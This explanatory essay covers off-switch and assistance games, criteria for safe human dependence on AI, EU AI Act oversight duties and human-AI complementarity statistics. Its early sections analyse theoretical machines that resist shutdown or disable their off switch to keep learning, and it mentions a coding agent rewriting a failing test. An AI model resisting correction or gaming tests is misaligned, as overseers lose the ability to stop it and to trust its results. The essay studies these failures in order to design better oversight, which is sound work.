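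This leads to an objection known as *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which favours assistance games. The machine defers because people know something that it doesn't. It could do even better by watching them until it had learned all it could, and then acting on its own. After that, it would expect a veto to be a mistake. A machine that foresaw this would already have a reason to avoid being switched off, so that it could finish learning and act later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a version of the problem. The person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide.

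If the machine ends up knowing exactly what people want, it may not matter that it stops deferring to them. The danger is that it learns everything its design allows and is still wrong about what they want. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips and uncertain only about which colour people like best.

If designers tried to make a machine safer by making it believe that it cannot learn people's goals by watching them, it would also learn nothing from a veto and so would have no reason to wait for one.

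One reply is that a machine may remain unsure what a person wants, no matter how long it watches her. A person who takes bread from a cupboard may want toast or a sandwich, and the action is sensible either way. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that such an observation cannot make a machine certain which of two goals the person has, however rational she is. The machine would then still have a reason to ask her, provided that she can express a difference that her ordinary actions don't reveal. This doubt doesn't help if her real goal is missing from the possibilities the machine considers.

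### A machine with a mistaken model of its goal

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a person cared about ten features of each action. A robot whose model left out some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. Milli and colleagues propose that a robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them, and keep obeying if it can't. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

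Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, adds a programming error to the machine's goal. A risky action is worth either +2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the machine value the −50 outcome at +54. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases. The machine then takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that the person is wrong. Averaged over all games, those cases alone lose the person 2.5 per game. She can gain at most 2 in any game, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

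The result changes if the programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order. The person can then ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine ignores her. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But the protection fails if the machine can avoid situations in which a shutdown order works. Carey tried compensating the machine for the reward it would lose by shutting down. This worked when avoiding those situations slightly reduced the machine's reward, but failed when it slightly increased the reward.

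Freedman and Gleave (2022) discuss this criticism in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, where *corrigibility* means a machine's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In a comment introducing the work, Gleave replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that the inventors of the framework never claimed otherwise. But people want an off switch mainly for when something else has already gone wrong, so Carey seems right that it should not depend on the machine having a correct goal. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and that the machine has no incentive to remove.

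### A machine that knows things the person does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system she has. An assistant has obtained code to do it and knows whether the code is legacy or modern, but neither knows what the other knows. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

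| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its request. She does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, she answers the same way and the average rises to 1.75. So even though both are rational and share a goal, the best plan has the assistant sometimes act without asking her.

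Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both types of code when she knows only the first digit of her version, but about only one type when she knows the exact version. A limited channel for messages can also make the assistant defer less. But if it can tell her everything it has observed, there is always a best plan in which it leaves every decision to her.

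Garber and colleagues argue that a person can reasonably object to a plan that earns more, because the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about, such as having a say. Their examples prove that these effects are possible but don't show how often they occur in practice.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a machine that ranks safety values above its task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh them. Nayebi claims that the machine would keep deferring to a person regardless of what either of them knew, even if the person made mistakes. The paper also shows that deferring doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a machine can obey every correction from someone whose corrections do harm.

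### What the model does not show

The off-switch game describes the incentives of an ideal agent that makes a single decision and can consult a person without taking up her time. Freedman and Gleave show that the result changes easily. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. If the machine proposes the bad one and the person tells it to shut down, it does better to stay on and propose the other. Letting her answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this, because the machine can then infer from a shutdown order that it has nothing better to offer. Asking also takes her time, so the best machine acts without asking when it is confident enough. Gleave would prefer such a machine, as long as its confidence is justified, to a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug.

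The theory also gives little information about how current language models behave. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits AssistanceZero with the first scalable method for solving assistance games. The system helped people in Minecraft, a building game, in a setting with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Developers usually train language models on human ratings instead, which does not require a model to assign accurate probabilities to what its user wants or to compare the value of asking with the value of acting. A model may ask for approval because its training rewarded asking, and may continue or stop for reasons unrelated to $\Delta$.

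An AI system can defer to a person without being uncertain about its goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent with no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, which would therefore have no reason to resist a shutdown. A permission prompt in a coding agent is simpler. Like Carey's hard-coded switch, it makes the agent wait regardless of the agent's estimates, even if the person approves every request. For such a system, $\Delta$ measures the check's value to the people who use it, which is zero if nobody ever refuses.

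## Criteria for judging a dependence safe

A person who refuses the right requests guards against only part of what can go wrong. Depending on an AI system exposes people to three kinds of failure, and they need a different safeguard for each. The system may become unavailable, so people need the skill to do the work themselves or a fallback that can do it. It may be wrong without showing any sign of it, so someone has to notice. It may work towards something they don't want, so someone has to be able to stop it.

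A second supplier protects against an outage, but not against a mistake that both suppliers' models make. A stop button does not help with an error nobody has noticed. Pressing it also shuts the system down, so people who can no longer work without the system have a reason to leave it running even when they suspect a fault.

### The same dependence in three jobs

Suppose an accountant can no longer work acceptably without a calculator, a radiologist without a tool that marks suspicious areas on scans, and a programmer without a coding agent. They are equally dependent, but the consequences of a failure differ.

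| | Unavailable | Silently wrong | Pursues the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | She borrows another | Rare, and a rough estimate exposes a large error | It has no aim beyond the keys she presses |
| Diagnostic aid | Patients wait, and some cannot | A missed tumour looks like a healthy scan | It may predict what earlier doctors wrote down, not who is ill |
| Coding agent | Work stops until the service returns | Damaged records may go unnoticed for weeks | It may rewrite a failing test and leave the bug |

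The accountant's dependence is harmless because replacements are cheap and easy to find. The radiologist's main danger is an error she doesn't notice, since it may not come to light until a year later, when the patient returns with symptoms. But the aid only advises, so she has time to disagree with it if she can still form her own opinion. A coding agent acts rather than advises, and may delete the table before the programmer understands what it is doing. She needs a way to stop it in time and a backup in case she can't.

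Whether it is safe to rely on a tool depends as much on the setting as on the tool itself. A nurse who works out drug doses on a calculator needs a second check, while an agent that can access only a disposable copy of the database needs very little checking.

### Whether the person improves the result

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed six main criteria for judging such arrangements, but no agreed standard combines them:

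- Human input improves the result.
- People rely on the system selectively.
- Unassisted competence survives where people need it.
- People form their judgement independently of the system they are correcting.
- The overseer has the power, information, attention and motive to step in.
- People can stop using the system at a bearable cost.

The first criterion comes from research on complementarity. If $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_{team}$ are the errors that the person, the AI system and the two together make on the same cases, they achieve complementarity when

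$$L_{team} < \min(L_H, L_{AI})$$

Many researchers treat complementarity, in which people and an AI system do better together than either would alone, as the goal of the collaboration. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that it is better understood as evidence that the collaboration is a reliable process. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. For example, a patient who can't check her diagnosis can reasonably accept it if the clinic's doctors have usually been right when working with their AI system in the same way. A record of complementarity supports her decision, because it suggests that the doctors or the system alone would have done worse.

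Such a record is of little help in judging any single case. Nobody can calculate complementarity until the true answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to believe the system about the patient in front of her. An update to the system can also make the record out of date.

Complementarity, where a person and an AI system together do better than either alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable process. If the system never errs, nobody can improve on it, but someone who accepts all its answers will still be right. Suppose instead that a doctor misses 50% of tumours, the system misses 45%, and together they miss 40%. The pair does better than either alone but is still unreliable. The average may also hide a group of patients for whom the pair does worse than the doctor alone.

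Ferrario and colleagues therefore want other evidence alongside it, such as whether the system predicts the right thing, whether anyone has tested it under the conditions of use, and who monitors it after an update. They imagine a forensic examiner who compares voices on robbery calls with recordings of suspects. She and her software usually agree, so combining their judgements adds little accuracy, and every extra comparison takes time and has to be defensible in court. The laboratory's work is reliable mainly because it uses the software only under tested conditions, has colleagues review the results and tests examiners' proficiency.

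They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, since organisations would then focus on that measure and neglect everything else. That seems right, but if human input doesn't improve the result, a buyer should stop counting the person as a safeguard against wrong answers and ask what else would catch those errors.

### Selective reliance, competence and independence

Researchers who study appropriate reliance argue for the second criterion because a person who accepts every output gives no protection against silent errors, and one who rejects every output gets no benefit from the system. Their evidence is mostly about beginners. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of which tested novices.

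The case for unassisted competence goes back to Bainbridge, who wrote about operators who had to run a plant when its automatic controls failed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give another reason to value expertise: a doctor who knows a disease well is more likely to notice when a system misdiagnoses it. Noticing an error may take less skill than taking over the whole job, perhaps in a hurry. A hospital with another radiologist on call may only need the one using the system to be able to notice its errors.

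Sterz and colleagues also explain why people should form their own judgement first. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant is more likely to think the risk is high, because the score draws her attention to whatever supports it. Her agreement then adds little evidence that the score is correct. The court could withhold the score until she has reached her own judgement, or make her think about the case for a while before deciding. Forcing people to think first seems to reduce the effect, but they then accept the system less readily.

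### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power* means that she can really change what the system does or what follows from it. She lacks this if the stop button is broken or her employer ignores her objections.
- *Epistemic access* means that she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
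- *Self-control* means that she can decide on an action and carry it out. A person who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack it if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions* means that she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use the same powers to push down applicants whom the system had ranked highly.

Meeting one condition well can't make up for failing another. A programmer who approves her fiftieth permission request of the day still has the power to refuse, but may no longer be paying attention.

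Sterz and colleagues also treat the first three conditions as the requirements for moral responsibility. This suggests a quick test for anyone appointing an overseer: if it would be unfair to blame her for an accident, she would not be an effective safeguard against it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports results that fit this account. Participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than those who had one. The finding is about how participants felt, so it doesn't show that a choice would have made them better at preventing crashes.

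It is easy to weaken an overseer's motive to correct errors by accident. A manager who must both fill a job with the strongest candidate and correct an unfair ranking may find the two duties conflict. If a company requires a written report for every override, an overseer who doubts that she can justify one may let a wrong output through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends designing the work to be motivating and satisfying. This may help with attention and motive, but it can't remove a conflict of interest.

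Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition is enough, which they say depends on the context. For example, a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions tool may need only someone who can disregard its recommendation. An organisation can therefore use their definition to find what its oversight lacks, but not to decide when that oversight is good enough.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

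European law makes several of these conditions legal duties for high-risk AI systems. These include certain systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and some built into products that EU safety law already covers. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the system must enable its overseers to:

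- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The list covers power and information well but has little on motive, although Sterz and colleagues note that the Act's large penalties give companies a reason to comply. It leaves out whether human input improves the result and whether people could still do the work unaided. It requires only awareness of automation bias, but Skitka's students followed a faulty aid even though they knew that the gauges were always right. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

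Article 14 comes closest to requiring independent judgement in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Two people who start from the system's suggested match may still make the same mistake.

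As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The rule for high-risk systems won't cover many risky dependences, because a system's intended purpose determines whether it counts as high-risk. An agent that moves a company's customer records probably doesn't qualify, even if the company depends on it heavily. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes draft guidelines under which a high-risk system remains high-risk when a person is added.

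### The cost of stopping

The sixth criterion is the least developed. VDE, a German engineering association, lists a duty for organisations to suspend their use of high-risk AI if risks or malfunctions arise. A hospital can do this safely only if it can treat its patients without the system, so the duty depends on someone providing a fallback.

A person can have causal power over a system and still be unwilling to use it. Sterz and colleagues count an option as real even if it is unattractive, such as pressing a stop button that would halt an entire production line. By that definition, a person has power over a system even if stopping it would close a hospital, though she may never use that power.

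An organisation can estimate the harm of losing the system by asking who would do the work if it stopped working, how much slower they would be, and how long they could keep going. A database migration that takes two days instead of a morning is bearable, but a payroll that nobody can run may not be. The answers can change within a few years as people lose practice or leave, even if the system stays the same.

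### Conflicts between the criteria

Keeping people in practice can reduce accuracy. Suppose a radiologist misreads 2% of scans with an aid and 5% without it. If she reads every tenth scan unaided, her overall error rate rises to 2.3%, or 30 more errors in 10,000 scans. Today's patients would be exposed to these errors to maintain a skill that may protect later patients. She could instead read every tenth scan alone first and then look at the aid's answer. This would keep much of the practice and probably most of the accuracy, but it would take longer.

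Scrutiny also takes time that people could spend on other things, and frequent requests for approval can make them less careful. An agent that asks less often may therefore improve oversight, if it still asks about the actions that matter.

### Who sets the thresholds

Ferrario and colleagues propose that a gain from working together is worthwhile if

$$\frac{\text{errors avoided}}{\text{cost of working together}} > \lambda$$

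where $\lambda$ is a threshold that the institution sets. Suppose an AI system misreads 80 of 1,000 scans, the radiologists misread 100, and together they misread 60. Compared with the system alone, they avoid 20 errors. If this takes 100 extra hours, they avoid one error for every five hours. The hospital could take its threshold from an internal rule, from existing rules about what a health benefit is worth, or from a consultation with experts and patients.

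Ferrario and colleagues suggest that hospitals may set a high threshold because they treat the interaction as expensive. The harm from a missed tumour is a reason to set a lower one. But the patient suffers that harm while the hospital pays for the time spent checking, so a hospital that decides alone has an incentive to check too little. Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to publish and justify the threshold, which would at least allow patients to object.

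Under the AI Act, the provider first decides which oversight measures are proportionate. European standards bodies are writing more detailed rules, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a provider who follows them will be presumed to have complied with the law. Courts can still find that the oversight was ineffective.

*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on human oversight from the German standards body DIN, has clauses on reaction time, testing for automation bias, overriding outputs and reaching a safe state. None of its clause titles mentions retained skill or the consequences of doing without the system. DIN published the draft in August 2026 and set the public enquiry to end on 7 October.

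Thresholds also need a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm in a minute that a stop button works, but she has to watch the staff deal with errors to find out whether they would know when to press it.

### Skills a machine has taken over

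One objection to the third criterion is that making people keep a skill wastes their time once machines can do the work reliably enough. Few people would call an accountant's work unsafe because she can't do long division, and on this view other skills will become just as unnecessary. The case of the AI system that never errs supports this objection, since a person who only accepts its answers is still part of a reliable process.

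The objection is right about calculators, but a diagnostic aid's reliability can change. Its error rate is known only for the kinds of scan it was tested on, and a software update or a new scanner may alter that rate. Someone then has to establish the correct answers without the aid. A few specialists who kept up the skill could do this by checking a sample, so not every radiologist would need to, but those few couldn't replace the aid during an outage.

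The skill that a coding agent takes over may not be the one people need to control the agent. A programmer can safely forget the commands for moving a database table, but if she forgets what the records are for, she may approve a plan that destroys them. It is unclear whether people can keep their knowledge of the records after they stop using the commands. Bainbridge's argument gives some reason for doubt, because the operators she described learned how the plant behaved by running it.

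## Testing whether people and AI together do better than either alone

Testing whether human input improves the result mostly means counting right and wrong answers. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors add anything to an AI system that reads scans. For each scan, it needs the doctor's own judgement, the AI system's answer, the doctor's final decision and the correct diagnosis. The doctor has to give her judgement before she sees the AI's answer, because afterwards nobody can find out what she would have said without it. The correct diagnosis is usually the hardest to get, since it may take a biopsy, a panel of specialists or a year of waiting.

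In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) sort such records into eight patterns, based on whether the doctor's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision are each right or wrong. They write each pattern as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Pattern | Doctor at first | AI | Final decision | What happened |
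|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | Nobody erred |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | She dropped a correct answer that the AI shared |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | She overrode the AI and was right |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | She gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | She accepted the AI's correction |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | She overrode the AI and was wrong |
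| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | She found an answer that both had missed |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Nobody caught the error |

Identifying a pattern by its digits is safer than using its name, because researchers disagree about the names. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three naming schemes. Pattern 011 is called "appropriate reliance" in one of them and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

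### The correction theorem

The pair does better than the AI alone if the final decision is right more often than the AI's answer. Both are right in patterns 111 and 011, so those cases cancel out. Writing $N_{101}$ for the number of cases with pattern 101, and so on, what remains is

$$\text{final} - \text{AI} = (N_{101} - N_{010}) + (N_{001} - N_{110})$$

The same subtraction for the doctor's first judgement gives

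$$\text{final} - \text{doctor} = (N_{011} - N_{100}) + (N_{001} - N_{110})$$

Now suppose that the doctor never departs from an answer that she and the AI share. Then $N_{001}$ and $N_{110}$ are both zero, and only two comparisons are left:

- *Human correction* holds if $N_{101} > N_{010}$. When she overrides the AI, she is right more often than wrong.
- *Algorithmic correction* holds if $N_{011} > N_{100}$. When she drops her own answer for the AI's, the AI is right more often than wrong.

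Under that condition, complementarity holds exactly when both corrections hold. This is the central theorem of Campagner and colleagues, and its proof consists almost entirely of the two subtractions. If people sometimes change an answer that the AI shares, complementarity can be tested by calculating both differences in full and checking whether they are positive.

If a hospital already knows that its AI system is more accurate than its doctors, it only needs to test whether the doctors' corrections make the results more accurate than the AI's alone. If they do, the doctors and AI together are also more accurate than the doctors alone.

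Collecting enough cases may be hard, because only overrides help measure how well a doctor corrects the AI. It takes about 100 overrides to distinguish a doctor whose overrides are right 60% of the time from one whose overrides are right 50% of the time. If a doctor overrides the AI on one scan in 20, the hospital needs 2,000 scans for which it knows the correct answer.

### Two clinical datasets

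Campagner and colleagues applied the test to seven sets of clinical records in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then decided. In one set, 21 medical professionals at a hospital in Siena classified heartbeat patterns on ECGs. In another, from a large European study of endoscopy, clinicians scored how active a patient's ulcerative colitis was.

| Pattern | ECG reading | Colitis scoring |
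|---|---|---|
| 111 | 415 | 2,933 |
| 110 | 0 | 15 |
| 101 | 71 | 494 |
| 100 | 12 | 141 |
| 011 | 71 | 174 |
| 010 | 102 | 345 |
| 001 | 1 | 52 |
| 000 | 168 | 182 |
| Total | 840 | 4,336 |

The ECG readers were right at first in 498 of 840 decisions, an accuracy of 0.59. The AI was right in 588 (0.70), and the readers' final decisions were right in 558 (0.66). Algorithmic correction held easily, since the readers switched to the AI's answer 83 times, which helped 71 times. But they overrode the AI 173 times, and 102 of those overrides were wrong. Human correction failed, and the readers and AI together made 30 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone.

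A hospital that only compared its readers with and without the AI would see accuracy rise by seven percentage points and call the system a success. The AI did help the readers, but the hospital would not know that the AI was more accurate on its own than the readers were when using it.

In the colitis data, clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone, which is complementarity. The final decision was right in 3,653 of 4,336 cases (0.84), compared with 3,583 (0.83) for the clinicians' initial decisions and 3,467 (0.80) for the AI. Clinicians were right more often than wrong both when they overrode the AI (494 times against 345) and when they switched to its answer (174 against 141).

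The gain over the clinicians alone is only 70 decisions, though, and only 33 of those came from switching to the AI's answer. The other 37 came from cases in which the clinician changed an answer that the AI had agreed with (52 for the better, 15 for the worse). On a yes-or-no question, an AI that agrees with a wrong answer cannot have pointed to the right one. The clinicians may have done better because they looked at the case twice. This kind of test should therefore include some doctors who look twice without an AI, or any gain from the second look will be credited to the AI.

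The counts also weight every error equally. If the 71 errors that the ECG readers caught were on average more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the 102 they introduced, the overrides did more good than harm even though accuracy fell. A hospital that cares more about missed heart attacks than false alarms should count them separately.

### The dominance trap

Three of the seven datasets showed complementarity.

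| Dataset | AI system | People | AI | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 |
| ECG reading | simulated | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | simulated | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | simulated | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 |
| Colitis scoring | simulated | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 |
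| Spinal X-rays | real | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal lesions | real | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 |

In every case where the AI was more accurate than the people, the pair did worse than the AI alone. When the people were more accurate, the pair always beat both. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a *dominance trap*. They suggest that people come to rely too much on a strong AI and stop catching its errors.

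Their counts do not support this explanation. If people had relied on the AI too much, they would often have given up a correct answer for a wrong one (pattern 100). This happened 12 times in the ECG data, compared with 102 wrong overrides, and 75 times in the bleeding data, compared with 649. In all four failures, people who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer about 85% to 91% of the time. The results were lower because people also kept their answer when they were wrong.

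This habit does more harm when the AI is strong. The ECG readers and the AI disagreed on 256 decisions, and the AI was right in 173 of them, so people who mostly stand by their own view in such cases will mostly be wrong. The trap is real in that a better AI makes it harder for people to add anything. But the usual remedy for overreliance, making people more sceptical of the AI, would probably have made the ECG results worse. Raees and Papangelis mention that people may reject advice because they believe they can decide well enough without it.

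These experiments recorded single decisions, so they could not have detected whether people gradually lose skill by relying on a strong system.

There are other reasons to be cautious about relying on these seven datasets. Five of them, including all four failures, used a simulated AI, so the experimenters decided how often the AI erred and on which cases, and therefore which side was stronger. Three of the datasets come from one study, in which the same 274 people made thousands of decisions on sets of 30 cases. These limits weaken the evidence that strong AI systems usually prevent complementarity, but they don't affect the theorem, which is only arithmetic.

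### Measures of appropriate reliance

Most studies of appropriate reliance report two other numbers calculated from the same counts. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often a person whose first answer was wrong switches to the AI's correct answer. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often a person whose first answer was right keeps it when the AI is wrong.

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{N_{011}}{N_{011}+N_{010}} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{N_{101}}{N_{101}+N_{100}}$$

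Someone who always distinguished good advice from bad would score 1 on both. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, the measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just held the same view. In the ECG data, this removes 584 of the 840 decisions.

The colitis clinicians achieved complementarity and the ECG readers did not, even though the ECG readers scored higher on both relative AI reliance (0.41 versus 0.34) and relative self-reliance (0.86 versus 0.78).

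The measures are rates, and complementarity also depends on how many cases each rate applies to. Let $D_H$ be the number of disagreements in which the person was right at first, and $D_{AI}$ the number in which the AI was right. Human correction then becomes

$$\text{RSR} \times D_H > (1-\text{RAIR}) \times D_{AI}$$

$D_H$ was 83 and $D_{AI}$ was 173 for the ECG readers, compared with 635 and 519 for the colitis clinicians. If the ECG readers had overridden the AI at the same rates but faced the colitis mix of disagreements, they would have made about 543 right overrides and 306 wrong ones, and passed the test comfortably.

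Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if both rates are above one half. By that definition, people can rely appropriately on an AI and still do worse than the AI would alone. Suppose a doctor and an AI read 1,000 scans. Both are right on 850 and both are wrong on 40. On 100 scans only the AI is right, and the doctor accepts its answer on 80 of them. On 10 scans only the doctor is right, and she keeps her answer on 9. Her scores are 0.8 and 0.9, which would count as excellent in almost any study. Yet together they get 939 scans right, while the AI alone gets 950.

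Complementarity doesn't require appropriate reliance either. The colitis clinicians rejected two-thirds of the AI's useful corrections, but clinicians and AI together still did better than either alone.

Some researchers avoid the conflict through how they define appropriate reliance. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI explanations, describes an account in which reliance is appropriate only if the two scores lead to complementarity. Under that definition, the scores alone are not enough to tell whether someone's reliance is appropriate. It seems better to keep the ideas separate, using human correction to judge whether the person's overrides are worth having, and the two rates to find which habit to work on if they aren't.

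The counts also set an upper limit on accuracy, because someone who only chooses between her own answer and the AI's will be wrong whenever both are wrong. In the ECG data, at least one of the two was right on 80% of decisions, so a reader who always chose correctly when they disagreed would have beaten the AI by ten points. The actual readers fell four points short of it. On the spinal X-rays the limit was 95%, which left plenty of room for improvement, because the orthopaedists and the AI rarely missed the same fracture. Campagner and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems whose errors differ from people's, rather than systems that imitate human reasoning.

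### Why no fixed rule guarantees a gain

If people are poor at settling disagreements with an AI, a hospital might prefer a rule, such as following whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no rule of this kind is safe, even if the person's and the AI's confidence levels exactly match how often each is right.

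They assume that the doctor and the AI are *calibrated*. This means that of all the scans to which the doctor gives a 90% chance of a tumour, 90% do have one, and likewise for every other percentage and for the AI. Suppose they read 150 scans with these results:

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Scans | Scans with a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
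| 20% | 20% | 40 | 10 |

The doctor gives a 90% chance of a tumour for 100 scans, of which 90 have tumours, and a 20% chance for 50 scans, of which 10 do. She is calibrated, and so is the AI. Each of them alone classifies 130 of the 150 scans correctly.

When they disagree, one is 90% sure there is a tumour and the other is 80% sure there isn't. Following the more confident side means reporting a tumour all 20 times and being wrong each time. This rule gets 120 scans right, fewer than either alone. Averaging the two estimates gives a 55% chance of a tumour, which leads to the same mistakes.

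This went wrong because the doctor's 90% is accurate over all her scans but not over the scans on which the AI disagrees with her. Peng and colleagues show that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns two calibrated estimates into a yes or a no does worse than the less accurate of the two in at least one situation, unless the rule essentially always follows the same side. They call the result a no-free-lunch theorem, after an older theorem that no search method works best on every problem.

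The one exception is certainty. If a calibrated doctor gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, she is always right, so following her can't hurt. Being 95% sure isn't enough to guarantee this. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one side decide and having the other override it only to correct obvious errors.

The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show how often rules fail in practice. It also doesn't rule out doing better by learning how the person and the AI behave together. In the example, a hospital with past records would notice that the scans the doctor and the AI disagreed on were always healthy. A rule based on that would get 140 scans right, more than either gets alone. It would also help if their errors were independent, but nobody can guarantee that. The pattern counts are the kind of joint record that a hospital needs. Without one, there is no guarantee that showing a doctor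 a percentage and leaving her to combine it with her own opinion will work, and the experiments suggest that it usually fails.

### What the experiments find on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of those experiments. It pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A *g* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

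| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

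People did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended, such as a text, the pair did better than either alone, but this gain rests on only 34 results and could be zero. The difference between these tasks and decision tasks, where people chose from a set of options, was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

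The most important factor was whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone, as in the clinical datasets. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, while people classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That may be so, but there is also a simpler reason. People classifying birds started eight points ahead of the AI, so if they mostly kept their own answers, they needed to switch correctly to the AI's answer only a few times for the pair to do better than either alone. People judging reviews started 18 points behind and gained 14, which left the pair four points short of the AI alone.

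These experiments predate most current AI systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and select papers and extract the data. It covers 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI ($g = -0.35$). Leaving out the most extreme experiments reduces this shortfall to $g = -0.20$.

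The agents may have missed or misread some papers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include. A larger problem is that few experimenters measured how well the AI did alone, so only 171 of the 1,955 results can be used to test whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

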